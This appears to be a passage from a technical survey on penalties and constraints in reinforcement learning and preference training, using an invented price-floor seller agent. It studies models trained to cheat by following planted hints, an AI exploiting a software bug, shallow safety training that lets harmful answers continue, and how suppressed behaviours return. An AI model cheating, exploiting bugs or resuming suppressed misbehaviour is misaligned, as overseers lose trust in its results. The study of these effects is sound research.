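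Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred answer. In one experiment, they trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the reply to a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the replies whose probability rose most.

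The cause is that similar answers have similar internal representations. As an invented illustration, suppose a model places replies on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the model in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. A reply's score then changes by the size of the move times its position on the scale. After a move of 2:

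| Reply | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | −2 | 24% |
| Never | 10% | −4 | 0.4% |
| Yes | 5% | +2 | 76% |

The lead of "No" over "Never" has grown, as intended, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Real models have thousands of such dimensions, and training also changes the replies' positions, but Razin and colleagues' theory describes the same effect. The more the two answers' representations overlap, the more the preferred answer's probability tends to fall.

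Training intended to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often made them refuse less. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In more than 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, so the method was often making one refusal less likely in order to make another more likely. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most in the models' representations increased refusals instead.

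The wording of the answers can have a similar effect. In *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, Tuan and Wang (2024) compare a good sentence, "I'm doing great today", with a bad one, "I'm doing great yesterday". Their approximation implies that once the good sentence is more likely than the bad one, DPO lowers the probability of the words the two sentences share.

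Unlike reinforcement learning with a penalty, DPO compares fixed pairs instead of scoring the agent's own attempts. But similar problems occur in GRPO, which does score them. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that right answers often gained very little probability, or lost some, when training also pushed wrong answers down. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studied models that use search tools and found that the problem is worse when wrong answers closely resemble right ones and when the model already gave the wrong answers a low probability.

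*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and the squeezing effect as a single phenomenon and proposes a training method to reduce it. The two can occur together, but they need different precautions. Squeezing results from the way scores become probabilities, and it shifts probability towards whatever is already likely. Displacement through similarity depends on what the answers have in common, which is why it helped Razin and colleagues to choose training pairs whose answers differed more.

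Near a price floor, a legal message can differ from an illegal one by a single digit. For example, "I can do $18.70" breaks the caddy seller's floor, but "I can do $18.80" doesn't. Penalising the first message could easily make the second less likely too, while probably having less effect on a message that quits the negotiation, which has much less in common with either. If so, the seller would learn to keep a margin above its floor and would lose some legal sales to the poorest buyer. Nobody has measured this in the bargaining experiments, but a simple test would be to count offers within a dollar of the floor throughout training.

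### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that training should rely more on what people reject and less on what they prefer. Its central claim is that prohibitions have a simpler structure than preferences. It is a position paper and reports no new experiments.

Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking, what they already know and how accuracy trades off against tone or length. A finite set of comparisons can't capture all of this, so a model may learn a shortcut, such as agreeing with the user. A prohibition is a separate yes-or-no condition that a checker can test without knowing anyone's full preferences. Each prohibition rules out some answers and, according to Cheng, never allows back any that an earlier one ruled out. After enough of them, nearly any answer that remains should be acceptable.

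A price floor fits this argument well because a program can check it and it applies to every buyer. Nobody could write a similar rule for the seller's best reply in every possible conversation. The argument also explains why violations disappeared early in the bargaining experiments, and Cheng cites Zhu and colleagues' results to support it.

Those results are weaker support than they seem. In mathematics, ruling out every wrong answer leaves only the right one, so training on wrong answers alone still fully defines success. A rule against prices below cost does not, because it permits thousands of worthless negotiations. Wu and colleagues' finding suggests that even a complete definition of success may not be enough when the model rarely produces anything good.

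The claim that closed regions stay closed holds for a list of rules but may not hold in training, where lowering the probability of one answer can raise that of another that an earlier rule had made rare. Razin and colleagues' chat models already refused most harmful requests, and further training in refusal made them comply more often. Cheng could fairly reply that ranking one refusal above another is the kind of preference the paper warns against, and the improvement from more distinct pairs supports this. But the problems in GRPO arose with plain right-or-wrong rewards, so avoiding preference comparisons does not remove the risk.

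The prediction that nearly any remaining answer will be acceptable fails when an agent has a useful fallback. A seller that always walks away breaks no rule about prices, honesty or manners, but it never sells anything. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions, and reserves preference learning for them. Profit belongs in the same group, so by Cheng's reasoning prohibitions would enforce the seller's floor, but its objective would need another signal.

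A designer who tried to capture the objective with more prohibitions, such as a ban on deals below $30, would rule out every sale to a buyer who can afford only $25. To allow those sales, the ban would have to vary with the buyer's budget, which the seller can't see. It would then depend on context as much as any preference does.

A demand can be worded as a prohibition and still be harder to satisfy than a floor. For example, learning to obey "Never charge less than the most this buyer would pay" is as hard as learning to bargain.

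## How large must a penalty be, and can it guarantee the floor?

The caddy seller's penalty of −1 could have been a hundred times smaller, and selling below cost would still have scored worse than walking away, because the penalty replaces the seller's whole reward. Many designers instead subtract a penalty from the normal reward. The agent then keeps the benefit of the violation, so the penalty has to outweigh it.

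### Replacing the reward or subtracting from it

Suppose the owner wants more sales and adds a bonus of 0.20 for each one. If the ordinary reward formula also applied below cost, a sale at $18.00 would score −0.046 + 0.20 = 0.154, compared with 0 for walking away. That difference is the gain from the violation, g. Subtracting a penalty λ makes the sale worse than walking away only if λ is larger than g.

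If a checker detects violations with probability d, the average penalty per violation is dλ, so λ has to exceed g/d. Imperfect detection also creates a threshold for a penalty that replaces the reward. An undetected violation earns g and a detected one earns −P, so the average is (1 − d)g − dP, which is negative only if P exceeds g(1 − d)/d.

| Violations detected | Subtracted penalty must exceed | Replacement penalty must exceed |
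|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.154 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.308 | 0.154 |
| 10% | 1.54 | 1.39 |

If the checker catches every violation, subtracting a penalty of 1 is more than enough. If it catches only one in ten, the sale at $18.00 still earns an average of 0.154 − 0.1 = 0.054 more than walking away, so training would encourage it. Replacing the reward with the penalty, rather than subtracting the penalty from it, lowers the minimum penalty needed by exactly g, which helps a lot when detection is good and very little when it is poor.

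The relevant g is the largest gain from any violation, which the designer may not know. For example, an offer to buy fifty caddies at $18.00 could make g much larger than 0.154.

The penalty's size also matters when the agent can't be sure whether an action will cross the floor. Suppose an action usually earns 0.5, but 1% of the time it causes a violation and earns −P instead. The average reward is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01P, which stays above 0 until P reaches 49.5. A robot on rough ground faces this risk constantly, while the seller rarely does because it chooses its own price.

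A replacement penalty of −0.01 would be large enough for the seller, but it would teach slowly unless the algorithm rescaled its rewards.

### When a finite penalty is exact

A finite penalty can, under certain conditions, have the same best policy as an outright ban. Engineers call such a penalty exact. The threshold it has to exceed is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, λ*, which measures how much extra reward the agent could earn for each unit by which the designer relaxed the limit. The argument takes four steps:

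1. Let f* be the highest average reward that any policy can earn without exceeding the limit.
2. A policy that exceeds the limit by an amount v can earn at most f* + λ*v.
3. After a penalty of λv, it keeps at most f* − (λ − λ*)v.
4. If λ is larger than λ*, this is less than f* for every v above zero, so the best policy doesn't exceed the limit.

If v is the probability of a violation and each violation brings the same gain, λ* is g. If v is the number of dollars below cost, λ* is a penalty per dollar. Suppose each dollar below cost brings in enough extra business to raise the reward by 0.10. A penalty of 0.08 per dollar leaves a gain of 0.02 per dollar, so the seller will price as low as it can. A penalty of 0.12 per dollar turns the gain into a loss, so the best price is exactly $18.75.

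The penalty has to grow in proportion to the violation, because a penalty that grows with the square is almost zero for small violations. A seller that gains 0.10x from pricing x dollars below cost and is penalized kx² does best at x = 0.05/k. That is 5 cents below cost when k is 1 and half a cent when k is 10, and no finite k brings the violation to zero.

The argument also depends on at least one policy satisfying the limit. If none does, the penalised solution approaches the policy with the least violation as the weight grows, as *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) explains for heating controllers. Step 2 must also hold for the policies the agent can represent. It does in a finite problem where the policy can choose any probabilities in any situation, but it is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network, which shares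 its parameters across situations.

Most importantly, the result describes the best policy, and training may never reach it. The caddy seller's −1 penalty was above the threshold from the first episode, yet violations continued in about 0.5% of training episodes. The learning signal weakens as violations become rare, and a language model that samples its words gives nearly every possible price some probability, including those below the floor. An agent can also get stuck on a poor policy that small changes don't improve, such as walking away from every buyer.

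### Adjusting the penalty to limit an average

A designer who doesn't know λ* can let an algorithm search for it. The Lagrangian method does so in a constrained Markov decision process, where the agent's average cost has to stay below a limit d. It alternates between the penalty and the policy:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost.
2. Add η × (average cost − d) to the multiplier λ, where η is a learning rate, and keep the result between 0 and an upper bound.
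3. Train the policy on its reward minus λ times its cost, and repeat.

In an invented example, the limit is violations in 1% of episodes and η is 1. When the seller violates its floor in 25% of episodes, λ rises by 0.24 in one update. Once the violation rate falls to 0.5%, λ falls by 0.005 per update, so undoing that increase takes 48 updates.

This method limits average cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how often that happens with a simulated car that drives to goals past hazards. The car had a cost budget of 25 per episode. They compared a limit on average cost with a limit on average excess, which counts only the part of each episode's cost above 25. Each row covers five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

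| What the method limits | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average excess, trained for one budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The first agent meets its average limit but goes over budget in more than a third of its episodes. Limiting the excess cuts that share by about three quarters and lowers return by 2%. The agents in the first two rows trained with budgets from 0 to 30. The third agent trained only for a budget of 25 and did even better on safety, but it lost 11% of the return.

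None of these agents stays within the budget in every episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also allow a small tolerance, partly because the multiplier would never decrease without one.

#### What happens when the limit is zero

Costs can't be negative, so an average cost of zero would mean no violations in any episode, except with probability zero. Setting d to 0 therefore seems to turn an average limit into a hard floor. With d at 0, however, every estimated violation raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it.

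Liebeskind and colleagues tried this with a simulated house in Brussels. The controller runs a heat pump. Its objective is to minimize electricity use, but it must keep the temperature within bounds around 22.5°C, which are tighter when the family is at home. One degree outside the bounds for one hour adds one kelvin-hour (K h) to the violation.

The algorithms SAC and DDPG were each trained five times with a violation limit of zero and an adaptive multiplier capped at 100. In all ten runs, the multiplier finished at 100 and violations remained. The experiments also included both algorithms trained with a fixed penalty weight of 100, and a controller that plans ahead using a model of the house. The figures are averages over 14-day test periods.

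| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| SAC, adaptive multiplier | 2.81 | 7.49 |
| DDPG, adaptive multiplier | 2.76 | 12.65 |
| SAC, fixed weight of 100 | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| DDPG, fixed weight of 100 | 2.83 | 5.17 |
| Planning with an exact penalty | 2.30 | 4.34 |

The limit was impossible to meet because every policy has some expected violation: an episode can begin with the house already outside its bounds, and the heat pump can't cool it. The multiplier therefore rose to its upper bound of 100, and that value, which the designer had chosen, then determined how the controller traded comfort against energy.

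But some of the remaining violations were avoidable. Given the same information, SAC with a fixed weight of 100 had about half the violation of SAC with the adaptive multiplier. Part of this difference may come from the choice of training settings. For the adaptive learners, Liebeskind and colleagues chose the settings that used the least energy with no more violation than the conventional controller. That is a loose standard, since the conventional controller had 59 K h of violation in the final tests. For the fixed-weight learners, they chose the settings with the lowest sum of energy use and 100 times the violation.

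Their data also show why the threshold for an exact penalty can be high. Between penalty weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one kelvin-hour took between 0.0004 and 0.003 kWh/m² of extra energy. Between a weight of 2 and the strictest design, it took 0.069 for the planner, 0.13 for SAC and 0.39 for DDPG. A penalty has to exceed the extra energy needed to avoid the last violation, which was roughly a hundred times the energy needed to avoid an early one.

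### Fixing the penalty in advance

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) identifies another drawback of a multiplier that changes during training: its guarantees hold only on average over the course of training. In an invented example, the limit is 10% of episodes, and training alternates between a policy that breaks the floor in 20% of episodes and one that never does. The average meets the limit, but the final policy may not. Theorists can avoid this by averaging the policies, but Pandit and colleagues consider that impossible for a large language model.

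They instead train a chat model with a fixed weight λ. A separate model rates the harm of each answer, and the training score is the average reward minus λ × max{0, average harm − d}, where d is the harm limit. The penalty is "rectified", meaning it is zero whenever average harm is within the limit.

They prove that the best policy for this score exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the reward. When rewards lie between 0 and R_max, exceeding the limit can gain at most R_max, so a policy whose penalty is larger than R_max scores lower than one that complies. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the possible gain doubles, and by this argument the required λ doubles too.

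The bound is conservative because it assumes nothing else about the problem. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points in the violation rate, it requires a weight of 1,000. In the sales bonus example, 0.154 would have been enough. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and don't calculate R_max, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained.

This penalty also limits an average, as they acknowledge. The penalty can differ greatly depending on whether the "max" is applied to the average or to each episode. Suppose nine episodes have a cost of 0 and a tenth has a cost of 200, with a limit of 25. The average is 20, so a rectified penalty on the average is zero. If the designer rectifies each episode separately, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires do, the tenth episode incurs a penalty because it exceeds the limit by 175, and the average excess is 17.5.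 With a limit of zero, the two versions agree.

Fixed weights become harder to choose when there are several limits. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that must complete tasks within limits such as those on tool use, response length and safety. Agents trained using GRPO with fixed penalties became more accurate in some settings, but didn't stay within all the limits across different kinds of task. The paper's own method rewrites the agent's instructions and gives each limit its own adaptive multiplier. It met every limit in all six combinations of task domain and model, while each method that rewrote instructions without adaptive weights did so in at most one.

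Exact penalties could also enforce the floor, using fixed weights above every threshold. But the designer would have to know those thresholds, and very large weights can make an agent excessively cautious. Dong and colleagues measure compliance by averages over a test set, and they warn that their method doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions.

### Ending the reward after a violation

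Termination-based methods make an agent lose future reward when it crosses a limit. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, used one to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach for targets under lunar gravity. At each time step, the method works as follows:

1. For each limit, divide the size of the current violation by a running estimate of the largest one so far, capping the result at 1.
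2. Multiply by the maximum termination probability for that limit, which is 1 for a hard limit and, by the end of training, 0.25 for a soft one.
3. Take the largest of these values, δ, as the probability that the robot earns nothing from this step onwards.
4. Multiply the rewards for this step and all later ones by 1 − δ.

The effective penalty is thus a share of the reward the agent still expects. Suppose a soft violation is a tenth of the largest so far, which makes δ 0.025. If the agent expects a further reward of W without the violation and gains g by committing it, the violation is worthwhile when (1 − δ)(W + g) is greater than W. That happens when g exceeds 0.0256W, which is 2.56 if W is 100 but only 0.26 if W is 10. A smaller gain is therefore enough to justify the same violation near the end of an episode, when little reward remains.

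A soft limit of this kind penalizes violations in proportion to δ, so the agent breaks the limit when the gain outweighs the penalty. It doesn't enforce a fixed standard, either on average or in every episode. A hard limit applies to every step, because any violation loses all current and later reward. It comes closest to a real floor, although the agent still has to learn not to violate it.

In 5,000 test episodes of ten seconds each, the robot never broke a hard limit, such as the ban on falling over. If the true violation rate were 0.06% of episodes, a test of this size would still have no violations about one time in twenty. The robot exceeded its soft speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so without exceeding the limit it could reach them only by travelling at top permitted speed for the full ten seconds. The objective therefore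 created an incentive to go faster.

#### How termination can reward a violation

Losing future reward punishes an agent only if that reward is positive overall. Robot designers often subtract penalties for things like high power consumption from the reward, and termination reduces these penalties by the same factor as the task reward.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for its task at each step and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. A soft violation with δ = 0.25 raises this to −1.5. A hard violation raises it to 0 for the rest of the episode, so the robot gets the most reward by breaking the hard limit as soon as it can.

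When the remaining rewards add up to a positive number, a hard violation still makes the agent worse off. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that soft limits still have a subtler problem, because power use often rises with the violation. A robot that strains its joints may gain speed, exceed its torque limit and have its power penalty reduced at the same time.

They fix this by making every part of the reward non-negative. They replace the penalty for high power with a reward of e^(−power/μ), where μ is a constant that sets the scale. This reward is 1 at zero power and 0.37 when power equals μ. Termination can then only reduce the total reward. They derived the problem from the formula and did not train a second robot with ordinary penalties, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

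The same problem arises whenever a violation ends an episode with a reward of 0 and the agent expects negative rewards from continuing. The caddy seller avoids it because its violations score −1 and its other outcomes score at least 0.

#### How one large violation can hide small ones

Dividing by the largest violation so far causes a different failure. Suppose the caddy seller trained with this method and once offered $8.75, ten dollars below cost. An offer of $18.70, five cents below cost, would then be only 0.5% as large a violation. Under a soft limit with a maximum of 0.25, the seller would have a 0.125% chance of losing its reward for that offer. An owner who wants a hard floor forbids both offers equally, so the seller's fixed penalty of −1 is the same for each.

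Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues met this problem in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) when they trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling object, grip it and stop its rotation. Large violations in one phase made the same limit almost ineffective in the phase that needed the most precision. They split each affected limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. With a single limit, training failed as they had predicted. The full method succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials.

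### How many samples does exact compliance take?

Even an ideal algorithm can need far more data to satisfy a limit exactly than to satisfy it approximately. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) quantified the difference in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* for problems with S situations and A actions, where the algorithm can use a simulator to test any action in any situation.

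They use a discount factor γ, meaning that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A constant reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The other important quantity is ζ, the room that the limit leaves. It is the distance between the limit and the safest average that any policy can achieve. Apart from constants and logarithms, an algorithm that has to come within ε of the best legal reward needs:

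- SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples if it may exceed the limit by ε
- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples if it may not exceed the limit at all

The first number is the same as for a problem with no limit. The second is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). When γ is 0.9, this factor is 1 at ζ = 10 (the maximum), 100 at ζ = 1, and 10,000 at ζ = 0.1. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

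The algorithm needs extra samples because of its safety margin. It can only estimate a policy's average cost, so it has to aim for a slightly stricter limit than the real one. Each unit of margin can reduce the reward by as much as the optimal multiplier λ*, which can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε in reward, the algorithm has to keep its margin to about ε(1 − γ)ζ and estimate costs that precisely. For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, it has to estimate costs to within 0.01 instead of 0.1, and making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples.

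Most agents can't choose which situations to test and have to learn from the ones their actions lead to. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) found the same gap for these agents. For episodes of H steps, its algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes when small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) when they are not. For tasks without a fixed end, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a bound that also grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

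In these theorems, the final policy complies exactly if its average cost is within a limit, even if individual episodes exceed it. A hard floor is stricter and corresponds to an average limit of zero on violations. No policy can have fewer than zero violations, so ζ is also zero, and the formula for exact compliance no longer gives a finite number of samples.

Some floors can still be learned. The theorems cover agents that must sample to learn what their actions lead to, and that must earn a nearly optimal reward as well as comply with the floor. A robot, for example, has to learn which movements end in a fall, so removing its last few violations may take a great deal of data.

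The caddy seller can compare $18.00 with $18.75 without any data about buyers, and it can comply immediately by walking away. The theory gives no reason to expect the floor to be hard for such an agent to learn. Its last few violations occurred because its policy still gave illegal prices some probability. They can't be due to missing information about the floor, since the seller could read it.

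## Is a penalised behaviour gone from the model, or only unlikely?

A penalised behaviour is usually still in the model, only unlikely. Researchers who examined models after an unwanted behaviour had disappeared mostly found that the underlying ability was still there, and further training often brought the behaviour back. How quickly it returned varied widely. In one experiment, models in which the behaviour had been suppressed learned it more slowly than the original model had.

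An agent can finish a test without a violation in three different states, and each calls for a different check:

| State of the agent | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| It still commits violations, but too rarely for the test to catch one | More episodes, or a direct reading of the probability that the policy gives to violations |
| It has the ability but doesn't use it | New training brings the behaviour back faster than a comparable agent learns it |
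| It has lost the ability | New training takes as long as for an agent that never had the ability |

If a test of n episodes finds no violations, it rules out only violation rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 1.2% for the caddy seller's 256 episodes, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 episodes. A quicker method is to stop the seller just before it names a price and add up the probabilities of all prices under $18.75. The sum will never be exactly zero, so the first two states differ only in degree.

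To find out whether an ability is lost or only unused, we have to retrain the agent and compare it with a control that starts at the same violation rate. In the two-action model of the learning rule, a single probability describes the whole policy, so an agent that penalties have pushed down to 0.5% takes exactly as long to reach 25% as an agent that started at 0.5%. If a real agent gets there faster than its control, it has kept something that its violation rate doesn't reflect.

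A seller can hardly lose the ability to name $18.00, because it needs that number to price cheaper products and even to turn down a buyer's bid of $18.00. Training can only change how likely it is to offer $18.00 when its cost is $18.75. Losing the ability is more plausible for complicated behaviour, such as writing a story with a plot twist.

### What training changes inside a network

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to count how often letters such as "a" occur in a string (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*). They then fine-tuned the networks, or trained them further on narrower data, to count only "b". In much of this data, the string had one more "b" than "a", so a network could succeed by counting "a" and adding one.

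Many of the fine-tuned networks then failed at counting "a". But in networks that had relied on the shortcut, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal signals, could also recover the number of "a"s in most cases. Jain and colleagues call the thin layer of changes from fine-tuning a "wrapper". With a higher learning rate, however, fine-tuning did weaken the original ability in some networks.

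Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same thing in a real language model, GPT-2-medium. They first located sets of weights that promote toxic words. They then used DPO to train the model on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, which cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Training left those sets, and nearly all the model's other weights, almost unchanged, but the model's internal signals activated the toxic sets less. When they made the weights that trigger seven of these sets ten times as large, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458.

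Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which studied four models, including GPT-2-medium. They copied the toxic neurons' activity after DPO into the original models. If those neurons were responsible for the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it, but it reproduced only 2.5% to 24%. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer, some of which reduced toxicity while others promoted its opposite. The toxic weights still barely changed, so Lee and colleagues seem to have been right that the ability remained but wrong about how training suppressed it.

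Training can also leave most of a response unchanged. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B chat models with their versions before safety training. The two versions differed mainly in the first few tokens of a response. Making the Llama model without safety training begin with an apology and "I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models often continued it.

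They attribute this to how reinforcement learning collects its data. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it there. The same could happen to the caddy seller. If it learns to quit whenever bids are low, it gets little practice at haggling near its floor, and its behaviour there may stay much as it was before training.

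However, training can reach deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a staged form of DPO on three models. This method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a response 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model's internal signals distinguish harmful text more clearly as a response gets longer, even when the model goes on writing it. Shallow training may therefore leave a model with internal signals that detect a violation but don't stop it.

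Jain and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and Lee and colleagues used DPO. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods, including reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They examined ten published models before and after training. GRPO, PPO, DPO and four related algorithms left 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

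That fits the idea that reinforcement learning preserves existing abilities, but doesn't prove it, because changing a few weights can have a large effect. The changes were also spread across nearly every layer, so "wrapper" is misleading if it suggests a removable coating in one place. These models were mostly trained on mathematics or human preferences, without a hard floor.

### How a penalty can teach what it forbids

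A model that makes one particular output unlikely has to store which output it is. Suppose a model picks one of 26 letters, each with a probability of 3.85%. Penalties then lower the probability of K to 0.01%, and the rest rise to about 4%. Anyone who can see the probabilities can now tell that K is the forbidden letter, as surely as if training had made it the most likely one.

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could use such knowledge itself. The model was Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, and the secrets were 2,560 passwords, each 16 tokens long and drawn from 26 possible tokens. The experiment had three phases:

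1. The model learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to avoid the 2,560 secret passwords after "regular", by preferring random ones.
3. The model learned to produce 95% of the secret passwords after the word "reverse", while the training against them after "regular" continued.

The other 5% of passwords appeared only in examples that trained the model not to output them. Yet after "reverse", their tokens became 13% more likely than chance, or about 4.35% each instead of 3.85%. The model had apparently learned a general rule to produce after "reverse" what it should avoid after "regular", and applied it to these passwords too.

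The effect was consistent over eight runs but small. A 13% gain on each of 16 tokens makes a whole password about seven times as likely as a blind guess, so the model would still almost never produce it. The 13% was measured at the effect's peak in phase 3, but random passwords measured in the same way stayed slightly below chance. Roger had to freeze half of the network during phase 2 and use the two cue words to get the effect. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the total.

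This experiment used DPO, not reinforcement learning, which Roger says would have taken much longer to make the model memorise the passwords. He expects a long enough reinforcement learning run to give the same result, but did not try one. One important difference is that an agent learning from its own attempts has to do something before it can be penalised for it, so all it learns from the penalty is that the act was forbidden. That can still matter if, as in Roger's example, an AI stumbles on a software bug, exploits it and receives the lowest possible reward. The AI may remember the bug in order to avoid it, and reproduce it in another context.

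A penalty on prices below cost reveals very little to the caddy seller, because its instructions already state the cost. A seller without this information could learn its cost from the prices at which penalties began.

### How quickly does a suppressed behaviour return?

Jain and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only leaves it unused. They trained small language models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. They then trained these models, and a control model that had never seen stories with twists, on stories that had them. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the models that began at the same rate as the control.

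| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models got at least as far in 30 steps as the control did in 300. These percentages are rough, since nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. The suppressed models' prediction error on stories with twists is stronger evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

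Forgotten facts behaved similarly in two experiments, neither of which involved a penalty. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that a model relearned them faster than a control learned them, even after an adjustment for what the model could still recall. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), editing a model's weights hid a memorised secret, but a probe could still detect it. One step of training on the secret restored it, while fifty steps of unrelated training did not.

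#### After training with a penalty

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, then compared several ways of suppressing the cheating. One was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one, which closely resembles the seller's penalty.

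Another was their own method, PEARL, a version of GRPO that starts some attempts partway through a cheating answer, so the model has to recover from mistakes it would seldom make by itself. Kim and colleagues used the same idea when they trained on the beginnings of wrong mathematics answers.

The table shows how often the hint turned a right answer into the planted wrong one. The last three columns each show this rate after further supervised training of the suppressed model, either on cheating answers or on unrelated reasoning problems.

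| Suppression method | After suppression | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The penalty's effect was no more durable than that of imitating good answers. PEARL did better, but mainly because it started with a lower cheating rate. Training on 2,000 cheating examples shifted the log-odds of cheating by 2.6 for the PEARL model and 2.1 for the GRPO model. Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three models.

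None of them clearly shows a retained habit of cheating, either. The original model followed hints in 26.1% of cases, and training on its first 2,000 cheating examples raised that to 70.3%, a change of 1.9 in log-odds. If He and colleagues used similar settings in both rounds, the GRPO model relearned cheating only slightly faster than the original had learned it.

The ranking also depends on the model. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples.

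#### When the reward changes

He and colleagues brought the behaviour back by showing the model examples of it. An owner who only drops the penalty shows the agent no such examples and may give it no incentive to change. If the caddy seller's ordinary reward formula applied to sales below cost, a sale at $18.00 would still score slightly worse than walking away, so the learning rule would keep discouraging it.

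A conflicting reward is more dangerous. With the invented bonus of 0.20 per sale and no penalty, a violating sale would earn 0.154 more reward than walking away. In the two-action model, the violation rate would climb from 0.5% back to 25%. This would take about six and a half times as long as the fall under the penalty, because the difference in reward between the two actions is that much smaller.

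The starting rate matters even more under reinforcement learning, because the agent has to commit a violation before the new reward can reinforce it. At a rate of 0.5%, the seller would still commit a few violations at every update step, but at 0.001% it would commit only about one every 200 steps. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes earlier safety training as a buffer for this reason. It found that this effect came from the safety training and not from the size of the model, although the degree of protection depended on the design of the environment.

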